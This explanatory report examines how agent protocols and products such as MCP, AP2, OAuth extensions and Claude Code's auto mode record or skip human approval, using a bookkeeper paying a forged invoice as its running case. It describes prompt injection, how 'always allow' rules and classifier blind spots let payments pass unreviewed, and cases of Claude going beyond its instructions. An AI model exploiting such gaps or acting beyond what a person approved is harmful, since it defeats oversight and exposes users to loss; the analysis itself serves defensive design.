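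In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect with so many bodies at work. One IETF group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, and another is working on how automated visitors can prove their identity to websites. The second group's work could help a supplier's website recognise the bookkeeper's assistant, but the supplier still wouldn't know whether the bookkeeper had approved the payment.

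The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST is not a regulator and has no authority over the text of MCP or A2A, but its guidance can still affect products when government agencies and large companies write it into their contracts. A bank that required its software suppliers to follow a NIST guideline on approvals could change their products without waiting for MCP's maintainers to act.

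### Is the foundation neutral?

Supporters of the AAIF argue that competitors will build on a shared protocol only if none of them controls it. When one vendor owns a protocol, everyone else depends on that vendor's plans and release dates. The foundation points out that A2A's more than 150 supporting organisations include direct competitors, and says this breadth "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls". When the AAIF launched, Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services likewise said that a neutral home for MCP lets developers invest with confidence.

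Anthropic no longer holds MCP's trademarks, and anyone can copy the specification. The Core Maintainers include engineers from rival companies. The rules require maintainers to publicly record their decisions and the discussions behind them, and to submit changes through the same process as outsiders.

The rules also give sceptics plenty of grounds for doubt. Soria Parra wrote the original governance model in July 2025, five months before the donation (Soria Parra (2025), in *Model Context Protocol Governance*). Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to it. A change then needs approval from LF Projects and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, whom the Lead Maintainers appoint and can remove. The other maintainers therefore couldn't vote to abolish the veto unless one of the two Lead Maintainers who hold it proposed the change.

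This doesn't show that either Lead Maintainer has favoured Anthropic. Both are supposed to explain their reasoning in public, and a company that felt cheated could support a rival version of the protocol. That threat is more credible from Google or Microsoft than from a six-person accounting firm, because a rival version is of little use unless many other companies adopt it.

Companies can also compete outside the foundation's existing projects. Engineers at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote Agentic Resource Discovery, a protocol launched in the summer of 2026 to help agents find services. Branscombe (2026) notes in *The protocol proliferation problem* that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her that there was "a land grab" as organisations tried to establish their own protocols.

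For human oversight, neutrality between companies matters less than who takes part. A committee could treat Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fairly and still adopt rules that suit all three better than they suit the bookkeeper. None of the AAIF's 49 founding members is a consumer group or a trade union. The maintainers are also expected to have "a strong bias towards MCP's design philosophy", which favours a simple specification, so someone who wants the protocol to impose more duties on developers may find it harder to become a maintainer.

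Business customers partly fill the gap. Bloomberg, a platinum member, wants companies to be able to use MCP within the rules for regulated financial services, and such customers have their own reasons to demand approvals and audit trails. Their needs overlap with the bookkeeper's, since her employer doesn't want to pay forged invoices either, but less with those of someone using a free assistant at home, who has no compliance department to ask for an approval step for her.

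## How can a protocol prove that a person approved an action?

Under MCP, a payment service can't verify that a person gave the "accept" it receives. To confirm that the bookkeeper approved the $4,800 payment, the service needs evidence her assistant couldn't have produced without her.

A digital signature, like the one on an A2A Agent Card, can prove that a person approved an action if the private key stays on the person's phone, where the assistant can't access it.

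Payment companies have done the most work on proving that a person approved an action, because a disputed payment leaves somebody with a loss. According to the documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the loss from a disputed purchase by an agent could fall on the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or the payment processor.

### AP2's two mandates

AP2 calls its signed records mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the launch version, which had separate mandates for the user's intent, the final basket and the payment. Version 0.2, the current one, has two:

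| Mandate | Main contents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The merchant's signed bill and a hash of it | The merchant |
| Payment Mandate | Payee, amount, payment method and the same hash | The wallet provider, the merchant's payment processor and, where there is one, the card network |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from data. Changing a single character of the bill changes the hash, so the hash ties both mandates to one exact bill. Using two mandates also protects privacy, since the merchant needs to know what the customer agreed to buy, while the bank mainly needs to know what she agreed to pay.

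Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. It could be a wallet app, a browser or a separate part of the assistant's application. AP2 "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The merchant, wallet provider and payment processor must therefore also check mandates with ordinary code, even if they use AI elsewhere.

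### Signing for the invoice

Suppose the supplier accepts card payments through AP2. (The documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a later addition.) Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, a payment that the bookkeeper approves on the spot goes like this:

1. The assistant requests the bill, and the supplier returns a signed copy.
2. The assistant picks a card from the firm's wallet provider and drafts both mandates.
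3. The trusted surface shows the bookkeeper the details, confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet provider, which checks it and returns a token for this payment.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with its own bill and starts the payment.
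6. The supplier's payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and its link to the bill.
7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

The fields below follow AP2's *Payment Mandate*, with invented values and a shortened hash. Amounts are in cents, so $4,800 becomes 480000:

```json
{ "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "q7RkX2...",
  "payee": { "id": "supplier_17", "name": "Harbor Paper" },
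  "payment_amount": { "amount": 480000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card_1", "type": "card" } }
```

The signature covers all of these fields, and the `transaction_id` is the hash of the bill. Together they catch most kinds of tampering:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone raises the amount to $48,000 after she signs | The signature check fails |
| Someone replaces the payee after she signs | The signature check fails |
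| A thief attaches her Payment Mandate to another bill | The hash doesn't match that bill |
| The supplier adds a late fee to the bill after she signs | The hash doesn't match the new bill |
| She signs for an invoice that was a forgery from the start | Every check can pass |

The fraud in the last row is the one the bookkeeper has most reason to fear. A fraudster who can register as a merchant can also sign a bill. If the bookkeeper approves it, her signature proves that she agreed to pay the fraudster.

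AP2's payee field also has no place for a bank account number, only an identifier, a name and optionally a website. AP2 doesn't define the contents of the bill either. If a fraudster changed the account number but left the supplier's name alone, the hash would reveal the change only if the signed bill included the account number. This matters little for cards, because the processor already knows where to send the supplier's money, but it could matter a lot once AP2 handles bank transfers.

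Even so, AP2 is much stricter than MCP. The wallet provider MUST receive a suitable Payment Mandate before it releases the means of payment, and the merchant MUST receive a Checkout Mandate before it completes the sale. An assistant that skipped the approval screen would have no valid mandate to give either of them.

The rule applies only where companies use AP2, though. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for example, AP2 is an optional extension. Once the extension is active, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires any attempt to complete a purchase without mandates to fail.

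### Approving a purchase in advance

When the bookkeeper is present, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job as AP2, according to the specification. She could open the supplier's payment page and click. AP2 is most useful when she is away. Version 0.2 added support for purchases made in the buyer's absence, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

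For these purchases she signs "open" mandates, which contain limits in place of a final bill. The open Payment Mandate might include:

```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "supplier_17", "name": "Harbor Paper" } ] },
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 500000 },
  { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
    "frequency": "MONTHLY", "max_occurrences": 12 } ]
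```

The open mandate also specifies the assistant's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it. When the $4,800 invoice arrives, the assistant fills in "closed" mandates for that bill, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The wallet provider and the supplier check that the bookkeeper approved the limits, that the right assistant signed the purchase, and that the purchase falls within the limits. They must treat any limit they don't recognise as failed.

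With these limits, the assistant could pay Harbor Paper $4,800 but not $5,200, and it couldn't pay anyone else. However, one approval in January would cover twelve payments of up to $5,000 each, or up to $60,000 in total. The bookkeeper could add a lower overall budget, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. The documentation's sample mandates expire after an hour, which would suit a ticket sale but not a year of invoices.

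If the merchant or wallet provider can't confirm that a purchase fits her limits, it can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the assistant can then ask her to approve the exact bill.

The design has some weak points:

- AP2 relies mainly on the assistant to avoid using one open mandate for several purchases at once. Wallet providers, card networks and processors MAY reject the duplicates. This is a strange place to put trust in a system that treats agents as attackers, although AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each mandate before the assistant's key signs it.
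- The documentation recommends that assistants let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't define a message for revoking one.
- The specification defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, yet its own example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies read the field differently, a limit could be wrong by a factor of 100.

Limits also capture only part of what a person wants. In the documentation's example, a user wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A merchant can check the price against a signed limit, but AP2's standard limits on a purchase cover only the merchant and the acceptable items. Unless the mandate lists the acceptable seats, the user has to trust the agent's judgement of "close".

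### Whose key signs?

AP2 allows two arrangements for signing. In one, a bank or other outside organisation that the merchant trusts issues the bookkeeper a digital credential. Her wallet app shows her the mandate and signs it with the key tied to that credential. The company that makes her assistant never holds the key.

In the other, the company that makes the assistant signs on her behalf. Its application shows her the details, and the company then signs with its own key. AP2 requires the company to keep the key away from the agent, so a hijacked model shouldn't be able to sign anything. But the supplier receives only the company's assurance that it asked her. MCP's "accept" message has a similar weakness, but here the signature identifies a company that others can hold responsible.

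Using the company's key is simpler to set up, because users don't need a credential in advance. The sample mandates in AP2's documentation use a key called "agent-provider-key-1", which suggests this arrangement. But merchants must then decide separately whether to trust each company that makes assistants, which probably favours large companies.

### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol thirteen days after Google announced AP2. *Protocol Deep Dive* explains that the protocol connects a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout and pays with a token from Stripe. Its approach is narrower than AP2's, and the merchant probably has to rely more on the companies that run the chatbot and issue the token.

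Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps a merchant's server confirm which agent is contacting it. The supplier could use the protocol to recognise the bookkeeper's assistant, but would need other evidence that she had approved this invoice.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2 and compatible with it. Google and Mastercard gave their work to the FIDO Alliance, where people from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. According to the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the group will evaluate these contributions and develop them further, so the final standard may differ from the current AP2.

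PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical body that the major card networks share, is working on proposed "Intent Services" that would let companies register and retrieve what a consumer authorised before, during and after a payment. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today. A shared record could help a bank that never received the original mandate.

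A merchant may have to support several of these schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winning protocol, because there "probably won't be one".

### Approval on the person's own phone

Most of what agents do isn't shopping. If the bookkeeper's assistant is about to delete a customer database or send a contract, no card network is involved to require a mandate. Engineers working on these cases mostly build on OAuth, but an ordinary OAuth token is poor evidence that the bookkeeper approved that particular action.

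Two existing additions to OAuth can narrow the approval. Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for permission in detail, such as "pay $4,800 to this account", where an ordinary request might say only "payments". Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) sends the question to the person's own device. Used together for the invoice, they could work like this:

1. The assistant asks the bank for permission to make the payment and says whose approval it needs.
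2. The bank sends the details to its app on the bookkeeper's phone.
3. She approves or refuses while the assistant waits.
4. If she approves, the bank gives the assistant a token that is valid only for that payment.

As with MCP's URL mode, the assistant can't invent the bookkeeper's answer. The same method could supply the missing permission when an A2A task pauses in the authorization-required state. The token shows that the bank was satisfied, but proof that the bookkeeper herself agreed has to come from the bank's records. With AP2, by contrast, the supplier can check and keep a mandate signed with her own key.

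Several proposals before the IETF would apply these ideas to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) aims to combine existing standards rather than invent new ones. Its six authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. They write that an agent "may receive input from a user, or act autonomously". When it acts for a user, the user "needs to delegate authority to the AI Agent", and audit records should preserve the connection between them.

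The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has a section called "Human in the Loop". According to API Evangelist's summary, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft uses CIBA "when a human has to approve". Developers can use this to get an approval once someone has decided that an action needs one. An IETF working group on the identity of software has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own. That gives the proposal more standing than most in this area, but it isn't yet a standard.

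Other drafts give human approval a larger role:

- IETF's *AAuth* (2025), a draft from May 2025, would have let an agent request a token "with human-in-the-loop consent" and collect it later, which suits a bookkeeper who is away from her desk. The draft expired that November.
- Liu (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization*, relates a new design to both CIBA and Rich Authorization Requests. It also treats the content shown to the user as a privacy issue. A detailed prompt helps the bookkeeper decide, but it may also display a supplier's name and bill on a phone that other people can see.
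- IETF's *PAP* (2026) proposes signed mandates for "human-controlled agent-to-agent transactions" of any kind, with no central registry.

The last of these addresses a case that AP2 leaves out. If the bookkeeper's assistant passes the invoice to an accounting firm's agent, she might want to pass on her mandate too, perhaps with a lower limit. AP2's designers think this is possible in principle but left it out of the current specification. However, anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a proposal is little evidence that companies will use it.

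### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature on an AP2 mandate shows that someone or something used a particular key to sign particular content. If the trusted surface worked properly, the signature also shows that the screen displayed the details and that someone passed the identity check. The AP2 documentation therefore goes too far when it describes a mandate as "non-repudiable proof of intent".

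The bookkeeper may still have misunderstood the request, or approved it without reading it. She may also have understood it but had no way to know that the invoice was forged. A note in the request such as "this supplier has never used this account before" would help with that last problem. AP2 has an optional field for risk information that the trusted surface collects, but it doesn't require the screen to show her a warning.

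AP2's documentation suggests that, in a dispute, a card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the customer's complaint. This would help her if the assistant had paid the wrong amount, but if she had signed for the forged invoice, the record would be strong evidence against her. AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, and it leaves the dispute procedure to others.

### Does liability explain the stronger rules?

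Liability is the most obvious reason payments have signed approvals while MCP has only a recommendation. The supplier, the bank and the card network can all lose money on a disputed payment, so each wants evidence that the others will accept. If an assistant deletes the wrong files through an MCP tool, the company that runs the tool often loses nothing, so it has less reason to demand proof that a person agreed.

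The design of the mandates fits this explanation. UCP describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds. Neither description mentions protecting the user from a bad decision. A company worried about liability may be satisfied with a valid signature, even from someone who wasn't paying attention.

Other causes probably contributed. Some regulators already require strong checks on online payments, and AP2's glossary refers to rules under which the payer must explicitly consent to details such as the amount and payee. Payments are also easier to standardise because nearly all of them have an amount and a payee. An MCP tool can do almost anything, so one approval record for every tool would be hard to design. And card networks can impose conditions on the banks and merchants that use them, while MCP's maintainers have no such power over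 developers.

There is too little evidence to tell whether liability is enough to make companies use signed approvals. If it is, AP2 should be common wherever agents make payments. But AP2's list of supporters doesn't show how many of them have processed a mandate, and nobody seems to have published a count of payments made with AP2. The sample programs in its documentation use mock payment providers. Google also wrote in the documentation that it expected AP2 to become critical "in the near future", once people delegate purchases to agents, which suggests that few people did so at the time.

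Customers may not be ready to let agents spend money either. In a survey that PYMNTS reports, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise a payment. Low use of AP2 might therefore reflect low demand for such agents, and would then be weak evidence of whether merchants want signed approvals. There will be better evidence if agent purchases become common. If merchants then accept most of them without a mandate, it will show that few companies felt they needed the strong design that concerns about liability produced.

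## Do the recommended approval steps produce real oversight?

Most agent actions don't carry a signature. For those, the bookkeeper relies on the approval step that MCP recommends. That step can fail if the assistant never asks her or if she approves without looking.

### Which calls lead to a prompt

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* and Anthropic's developer documentation describe what four products do when an agent wants to call an MCP tool:

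| Product | What happens by default | Setting that removes the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code with GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | The user has to confirm the call unless she has already approved the tool | "Allow all" |
| Agentforce Vibes (Salesforce) | In the recommended mode, read-only calls run and calls that change something need approval | "Bypass (trust all)" |
| Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic) | The agent pauses until someone approves | `always_allow` |
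| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A second AI model reviews the call, and the user sees a prompt only in certain cases | `bypassPermissions` |

Users of two other coding tools describe frequent prompts. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a user of the Cursor editor reports having to choose between approving every call and allowing a tool permanently. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user of Google's Antigravity complains that it prompts him to approve every call and that he can't find a way to stop it. Either product may have changed since.

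The first three products in the table follow MCP's recommendation fairly closely. Claude Code used to as well. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still asked before every file change and shell command by default. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers, and it now starts interactive sessions in that mode on every plan. The change also affects the bookkeeper, though she doesn't write code. On 22 October, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most Claude apps would switch to auto mode by default the following week for customers on three of its paid plans.

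In auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews most actions that could do damage. It allows or blocks each one based on what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. A blocked agent usually looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

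Anthropic, which created MCP, no longer follows the protocol's best-known safety recommendation by default in its own coding agent. The specification allows this, and Anthropic says it made the change because people turned out to be poor reviewers.

### What "always allow" covers

Even an assistant that asks for approval by default soon stops asking about some actions, because users save their answers. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a saved rule can cover one MCP tool or every tool on a server. Suppose the bookkeeper allows every tool on her accounting server when it offers only invoice searches. If the server later adds `pay_invoice`, her rule covers that too. Claude Code applies such rules before it consults the classifier, so neither she nor the classifier would review the payment.

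A server can also change an existing tool. The server writes the description that the model reads when deciding how to use the tool, so a new description can change what the agent does. Claude Code's rules contain only the names of the server and the tool, so a rule would presumably still match after the server had rewritten everything else. Microsoft explains how to review or reset saved approvals and how to trust a whole server with one checkbox, but doesn't mention asking the user again when a description changes. Anthropic's *Permission policies* addresses part of the problem by having Managed Agents ask for approval before using MCP tools by default, so that tools a server adds later can't run unapproved.

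The bookkeeper probably wants a rule such as "pay suppliers we have paid before, up to $500, and ask me about the rest". Neither company documents a ready-made MCP rule that depends on the amount or the payee. A programmer could write one for Claude Code using a hook, a small program that checks each call before it runs, but a six-person firm is unlikely to have a programmer.

The pressure to reduce approval prompts is steady. GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* plans to save approvals that currently expire when a session ends, so that developers don't have to repeat them. Spendesk's *Managing MCP permissions in Claude Code*, a guide for finance staff from a spending-management software company, promises to show them how to "unblock yourself for good". The tools it names look up spending and unpaid bills, so the advice is reasonable for those tools. But a bookkeeper who learns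 to silence harmless prompts may use the same setting on a tool that makes payments.

Her employer can protect her better than she can protect herself. Microsoft lets organisations mark tools that always need manual approval, and Claude Code still prompts for tools that an organisation has set to "ask", provided the setting reaches that session. Her own settings may be less effective. In the Claude apps she can set a tool to "Needs approval", but Hartherz's developer note *Claude* warns that auto mode treats such a tool as allowed.

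### How many calls have a person behind them?

Researchers have measured MCP servers much more than the assistants that call them, and there doesn't seem to be any independent survey of how often assistants ask for approval. The server studies do show that many servers let anyone connect without a login, which also weakens oversight because those servers can't identify the person whose approval they should have.

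The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. The sample isn't limited to MCP. A Claude model read the context of each call and judged whether a person was involved:

| Calls in the sample | Share |
|---|---|
| Some safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
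| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| Action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Someone who only gives instructions at the start might count as "involved in some way" without approving anything. Claude also sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimate as an upper limit. This means at least a quarter of the calls probably had no human involvement that Anthropic could see, although some customers may review the results in their own software.

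Human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex. This may be because long tasks have more steps to approve, and because experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, take on more of the difficult work.

### What people do when asked

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% earlier in the year. The company doesn't say how many prompts or users either figure is based on.

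A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. That comparison is weak evidence at best, because people often send back a draft plan to improve it rather than because it's dangerous.

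The settings people choose are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow certain shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

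Experienced Claude Code users rely less on manual approval but interrupt more often. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to above 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

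That may be right for programmers, who can test code and restore an earlier version. It's less reassuring for payments, where interrupting after the money has left is too late. The interruptions may also reflect harder tasks. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), neither of which is quite the same as catching a dangerous action.

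### A test with planted commands

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

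| Result | Commands, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Tester refused | 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier blocked | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier blocked, tester approved | 800 |
| Tester refused, classifier allowed | 6 |

By these figures, 110 commands got past both the classifier and the testers. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. For this kind of danger, adding an ordinary approval prompt to a good automatic check would have achieved almost nothing.

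The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though people who get through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. The early rate is more worrying. Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue can't be the main reason they failed.

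The testers may have done worse than people would in real use. They weren't working on their own projects, had nothing to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. A bookkeeper answerable for her firm's money has more reason to check. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells agents that are more useful when they run for hours without interruption. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss easily on these grounds, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study in which ordinary users did well.

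Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. If the bookkeeper writes "clear this month's invoices", the classifier could similarly treat that as agreement to pay one of them into an account that nobody at the firm has seen before.

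A forged invoice would be especially hard for this design to catch. Anthropic removed the contents of emails, files and web pages from the classifier's input so that hostile text couldn't influence it. The classifier would receive the bookkeeper's request to pay Harbor Paper and a payment that seems to match, but not the forged email that supplied the account number. A separate filter scans incoming content for hidden instructions, but a forged invoice needn't contain any. A person who remembers the supplier's usual bank could do better here than a model that blocks 89% of dangerous shell commands. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

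### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. The paper considers this a deeper problem than tired people clicking "approve".

Their argument starts from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to take over. An agent makes the problem worse because it produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The user also wants to get her own work done, so she has a reason to let the agent continue.

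This might happen to the bookkeeper over a year. At first she compares each invoice with the supplier's record. The assistant is nearly always right, so she starts to skim. After some months she no longer remembers which bank Harbor Paper uses, and a new account number doesn't seem odd to her. By then she could read the dialog carefully and still approve the forgery.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

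The position paper has no experiment of its own, and its claims rest on research of uneven strength. The best-supported claim is that people trust automated suggestions too readily and struggle to stay alert when a system seldom fails. Mitchell and colleagues base it on decades of work on automation, and the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with it.

The claim of lasting damage is weaker. They cite research on people losing skills and thinking less critically when they use AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call that evidence "initial", and writing an essay is very different from reviewing payments. Brain connectivity also doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. For agents, they rely on developers' accounts of their own work and on research into shortcuts that experienced programmers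 take, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. Those shortcuts are bad for oversight, but they may be habits rather than lost abilities.

The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper calls it "potential". Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often also fits poorly with the simple idea that people become passive. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months, plant errors at intervals in the work they review, and compare them with people who did the job without an agent. Mitchell and colleagues ask for more research of this general kind.

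Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will learn to oversee agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns something for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and the person is expected to authorise its actions. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. These arguments have some force, but users may still adapt in a narrow and repetitive job such as paying invoices, where a firm can teach its staff exactly what to check.

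Their practical proposals would also help with ordinary inattention, so they don't depend on the strongest claim. The bookkeeper could enter the supplier's usual bank details before the assistant shows her its version. Her employer could occasionally plant a forged invoice to see whether she catches it, or have a second person check payments to new accounts. She could also process some invoices without the assistant, to stay in practice. These measures take time, and planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

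### Asking less often

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant makes 300 tool calls a day and asks her to approve each one. At 10 seconds a prompt, she spends 50 minutes a day answering. Ten seconds is enough to read an amount and a name but not to look up a supplier's record. If each check took a minute, she would need five hours.

Most of that effort would go on searches and file reads. If 0.8% of her assistant's calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, only two or three of the 300 would be. She could spend five minutes on each, phone the supplier if necessary, and still save more than half an hour. Her share is probably higher, because nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where people can undo most things. If the assistant made ten payments a day, checking each for five minutes would take the same 50 minutes as 300 quick clicks and be a much better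 use of her time.

An international group has endorsed this case for selective oversight. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because people can't approve every step of a long task, its companion report on agents recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use another AI system to help.

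The companion report cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. A first payment of $4,800 to an unknown account would probably meet the first three.

Companies have built versions of this. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro made a tool that approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped it once auto mode became available. Bengio and colleagues write that OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

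Another approach is to have the user decide at the start. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which Claude presents a plan that the user can edit and approve as a whole. This works well when the bookkeeper is choosing which six invoices to pay this week, but badly for checking the bank details, because the assistant may not open the forged invoice until after she has approved the plan.

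Selective oversight depends on choosing the right moments for human review. If a classifier or label treats the forged payment as routine, the bookkeeper never gets the chance to catch it. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Fewer prompts can also leave her less prepared. Mitchell and colleagues support saving people's attention for decisions that need it, but they warn that someone who rarely has to intervene loses track of what the system is doing. A bookkeeper who sees two prompts a day instead of 300 will be less tired, but she may know less about the payments behind them. Rare prompts therefore need to include more information. A dialog that showed the account the firm paid last time beside the new one would help her notice a change, which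 "Allow `pay_invoice`?" alone would not.

The Singapore Consensus would also let agents earn more freedom by performing reliably. For payments, a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of payments still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. And if none of the 300 invoices it paid was forged, its record is no evidence of how it would handle a forgery.

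Anthropic's February study concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that conclusion, but the evidence supports it. Requiring approval for a few kinds of action, such as payments to new accounts, could still be useful. The test with planted commands covered routine prompts in coding sessions, and nobody seems to have run the same test on rare, well-explained prompts about money.

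### What a selective prompt needs to know

An assistant can ask at the right moment only if it has the right information about the call. MCP's risk labels supply some of it:

| What the decision depends on | Do MCP's labels supply it? |
|---|---|
| Whether the call changes anything | Yes, if the server is honest |
| Whether it involves outside parties | Roughly |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Partly: there is a label for destructive changes, but a payment destroys nothing |
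| How much is at stake | No |
| Whether it exposes sensitive data | No |
| Whether it is unusual for this user | No |
| Where the details came from | No |
| What the user has already approved | No |

Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how OpenAI's Codex coding agent is supposed to use the labels. A read-only tool may run without a prompt, and a destructive one always needs approval. A tool that is neither, but deals with outside parties, counts as medium risk. An honestly labelled payment tool could therefore get the same rating as a tool that posts a comment on a website.

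Most of the gaps arise because a label describes a tool, while the risk depends on the particular call. `pay_invoice` has the same labels whether it sends $4.80 to a familiar supplier or $4,800 to a stranger. The assistant can read the amount in the call's inputs, but services may give the field different names, such as `amount` or `total_due`, and may count in dollars or cents. A general rule such as "ask above $1,000" therefore needs a shared way to mark which input holds the amount.

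The assistant can't work out the rest from the call. Only the payment service or the firm's accounts can show that a bank account is new. The assistant may have information showing that the number came from an email, but it has no standard field for recording this. Elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question, suits these cases better than labels because the server can ask about one call after checking its own records. It remains optional, and the server has to state the reason for the question in ordinary text.

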